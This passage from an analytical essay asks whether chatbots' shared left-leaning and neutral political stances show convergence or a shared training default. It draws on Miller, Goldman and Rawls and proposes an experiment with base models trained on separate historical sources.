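The coin toss is a simplification. Unrelated writings could still favour the same side of a question, which would make a match more likely under the default hypothesis and therefore less informative. Ten political questions also wouldn't provide ten independent tests, because stances on different questions tend to go together.

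### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Boaz Miller takes up a similar question about experts in *When is consensus knowledge based?* He argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. He discusses Alvin Goldman's example of a group that blindly follows a guru, much like the ten advisers who took their answer from one newspaper. For Goldman, a second person's agreement counts as further evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

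Aviezer Tucker, whom Miller also discusses, requires a group that is large, free from coercion and so varied that its members share nothing else that could explain their agreement. Chatbots are not nearly varied enough. Ceron and colleagues found that the political content of training collections that don't overlap has an average correlation of 0.96.

In *The Epistemology of Agreement and the Independence Thesis*, Lougheed warns against demanding complete independence. Climate scientists and evolutionary biologists rely on one another's research, so a strict rule would discount their agreement too. That is a good reason to reject the strict rule, but it doesn't show that agreement among chatbots should count. Scientists who read the same papers also make measurements that could contradict them, whereas a chatbot answering a question about the minimum wage usually has only the text it learned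 from.

Miller therefore looks for varied lines of evidence and a socially diverse group. He also requires that the members agree about the same thing. At a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates approved a joint document whose key terms, such as "reproductive rights", each side could interpret in its own way. The chatbots' agreement on the Swiss questionnaire may be partly of this kind, since the same models voted differently on actual referenda.

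Even a varied group can agree by accident. Miriam Solomon argues that different biases sometimes push different scientists to the same conclusion. Tucker thinks this is unlikely in a large and varied group, but Miller finds his objections unconvincing. Web text could push one chatbot to the left, while over-agreeable training examples push another the same way. Even models trained on unrelated text could agree this way, so researchers would need to examine why each one gives its answer.

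### The best case for each side

Supporters of the shared default can argue that post-training can remove the stances because it created them, which is a better argument than the ease of retraining. Bhatia and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's stances supports this. On this account, the models agree because their developers train them on similar examples, and training on new examples reverses the effect.

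The account is incomplete, because Ceron and colleagues found left-leaning stances in most of their base models. The inference from "training created it" to "it is merely a default" is also too broad, because it would apply equally to arithmetic. Children learn arithmetic at school, and a bad enough school could presumably undo it, but children in unconnected schools still learn that seven and five make twelve. Different training data produced different stances, which counts against convergence and would still do so if the stances had been very hard to reverse.

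The best argument for convergence is based on where models end up, and it is compatible with every retraining result. Models from several countries lean left. Larger models have more similar preferences, and reward models trained only on truthfulness favoured left-wing statements. There is also some weak evidence that models return to the left after retraining. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* mixed general answers into its economics data and found that a significant shift remained on all ten political topics for the left-trained model but on only two for the right-trained one.

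Each of these findings also has a more ordinary explanation, either shared data or the content of the training examples. The view that the agreement is a shared default is therefore better supported at present, mainly because changing the training text or the example answers changed the models' stances. The ease of retraining adds almost no further support.

### Neutrality as the shared value

Perhaps models would converge on neutrality instead of left-of-centre stances. The philosophical case for this comes from *Political Liberalism* (1993) by the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, Rawls held that conscientious people will always disagree about the deepest moral and religious questions, because the questions are hard and people's experiences differ. In his view, reasonable citizens accept this and don't force their worldview on others.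 When they settle fundamental political matters, they give reasons that every citizen could accept. Rawls called this public reason.

If capable models would reason this way however developers built them, they might all decline to take sides on abortion. Neutrality training would then bring them sooner to a position they would have reached anyway. Two facts support this. Rival companies with different politics have all promised some form of neutrality, and Anthropic began training for it before the US government required it.

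The obvious answer is that developers and a government imposed this neutrality. Rawls wanted citizens to endorse their basic political arrangements freely, "not because they are dominated or manipulated or kept uninformed", as the encyclopedia puts it. A model has no comparable freedom to reject its training, and the companies have commercial reasons to promise balance whether or not it is the right policy. Agreement is poor evidence for a view if people would have reached it whether or not the view was correct. Miller describes a similar case from 1956, when American geneticists hid their disagreements about safe levels of radiation because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

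Rawls contrasted a consensus that people support for their own moral reasons with a modus vivendi, a truce that may collapse when the balance of power shifts. The budget office's memorandum is due to expire in December 2027. If the companies abandon neutrality once that pressure is gone, their agreement was probably a truce. If they keep it, they might still be doing so for the sake of their customers rather than for moral reasons.

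Because developers imposed neutrality on today's models through training, the models' agreement on it can't count as evidence of convergence. Neutrality could still be a value that reasonable agents would converge on, however. Developers also train models to condemn cruelty, and reasonable agents might well converge on that.

The appeal to Rawls has deeper problems. He defines reasonable citizens as willing to seek mutually acceptable terms, so they agree on something like public reason almost by definition. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he accepts that people who reject constitutional democracy will also reject public reason. A model trained only on such people's writings might never arrive at it.

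Public reason also differs greatly from the neutrality that developers train into models. It applies mainly to judges, legislators, other officials and voters when they decide fundamental matters, and barely at all to tax rates or conversation over dinner. A judge who follows it still has to decide the case, whereas a neutral chatbot can just list both sides. Rawls wasn't neutral about economics either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every political conception he counted as liberal provides basic health care for all and a decent distribution of income, and libertarianism doesn't qualify. Models that converged on Rawls's principles would therefore lean left in American debates about health care.

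Agents could also agree to be neutral but mean different things by it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and thought no society could achieve all three. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) adds that the ideal of neutrality itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Models can converge on neutrality only if it is a value, but then it is also a position that some people reject.

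### A better experiment

A better experiment would begin with base models that learned from separate sources. Some partial examples exist. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* is a base model with 13 billion weights that learned from 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English published before 1931. It has a counterpart trained on modern text with the same architecture and amount of training computation, so researchers can vary the text while keeping most other things constant. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares talkie with other historical models, whose training texts end between 1875 and 1913. All of them predict text from after their cutoff less well than earlier text, as one would expect if little modern writing had leaked into their training data.

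These models aren't fully independent of modern ones, because today's writers inherited ideas from the books of 1930 and modern training collections contain many of those books. Models trained only on Chinese or Arabic writing would be useful additions. Researchers should avoid the existing assistant version of talkie, because its developers used another language model to judge its answers during training, which could have passed on modern political leanings. They could reuse its other training examples, which came from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias.

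The questions must make sense for every model. A model trained on text up to 1930 can't usefully be asked about a carbon tax, but it can be asked about tariffs, the death penalty or a minimum wage. Questions about near-universal norms, such as returning a lost wallet, would serve as the comparison. If the models trained on separate sources already agreed with today's chatbots on the contested questions, that alone would be strong evidence of convergence.

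Researchers would then train copies of each model against one contested stance and one near-universal norm, using the same amount of training for each and a placebo run for comparison. This would measure how much each resists retraining, giving an estimate to replace the invented 90%.

Finally, the researchers would train every copy on ordinary material and measure which stances return. The choice of material matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested a version of Llama that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic examples. The model scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. After training on general helpfulness examples, it scored 35.7%, but after training on code it scored 65.2%, not significantly different from the original. The helpfulness training also lowered the score on the test's control questions, so some of the drop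 may reflect poorer answers in general. Still, ordinary material can weaken a value that doesn't appear in it, so the experiment should use several kinds, such as code, chemistry and general conversation, and check each for political content.

A stance could return simply because fine-tuned models tend to rebound. Huang and colleagues found that this happens after both good and bad training. To measure the rebound, researchers could give each model an arbitrary preference, such as oak over beech, then reverse it and see how much of it comes back. They would also need to know where each political stance returns to. For the model from source k, let a_k be its original stance, f_k its stance after the ordinary training, and m the stance that today's chatbots share. Then

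$$C_k = |f_k - a_k| - |f_k - m|$$

is positive if the model ends up nearer to today's chatbots than to its own starting point, and negative if it ends up nearer to where it started. Suppose that a model starts at −4 on a scale where today's chatbots are at +4. If it ends at +3, C is 6, and if it returns to −3, C is −6. Positive values across all the sources would favour convergence, and negative values would favour elasticity. The measure is useful only where the original stance differs from that of today's chatbots, and the researchers should reverse stances in such a way that the training itself doesn't push the model towards m.

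One kind of further training could imitate reflection. Rawls thought that people justify their political views by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until they reach "reflective equilibrium", where the two fit together. Researchers could reward a model for making its own answers consistent, without specifying which ones it should give up. They would need a mechanical check of consistency, because a modern chatbot judging the answers might reward those that match its own politics. If models from unrelated sources became more consistent and also moved towards the same stances, a shared default would be a poor explanation for their agreement.

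If models trained on different sources didn't reach similar stances, a defender of convergence could say that a model with 13 billion weights is too weak to reason its way to them. To test this, researchers should train models of several sizes on each source and state their predictions in advance. If the defender is right, the stances of models from different sources should move closer together as the models grow, even after adjusting for larger models' tendency to answer more consistently.
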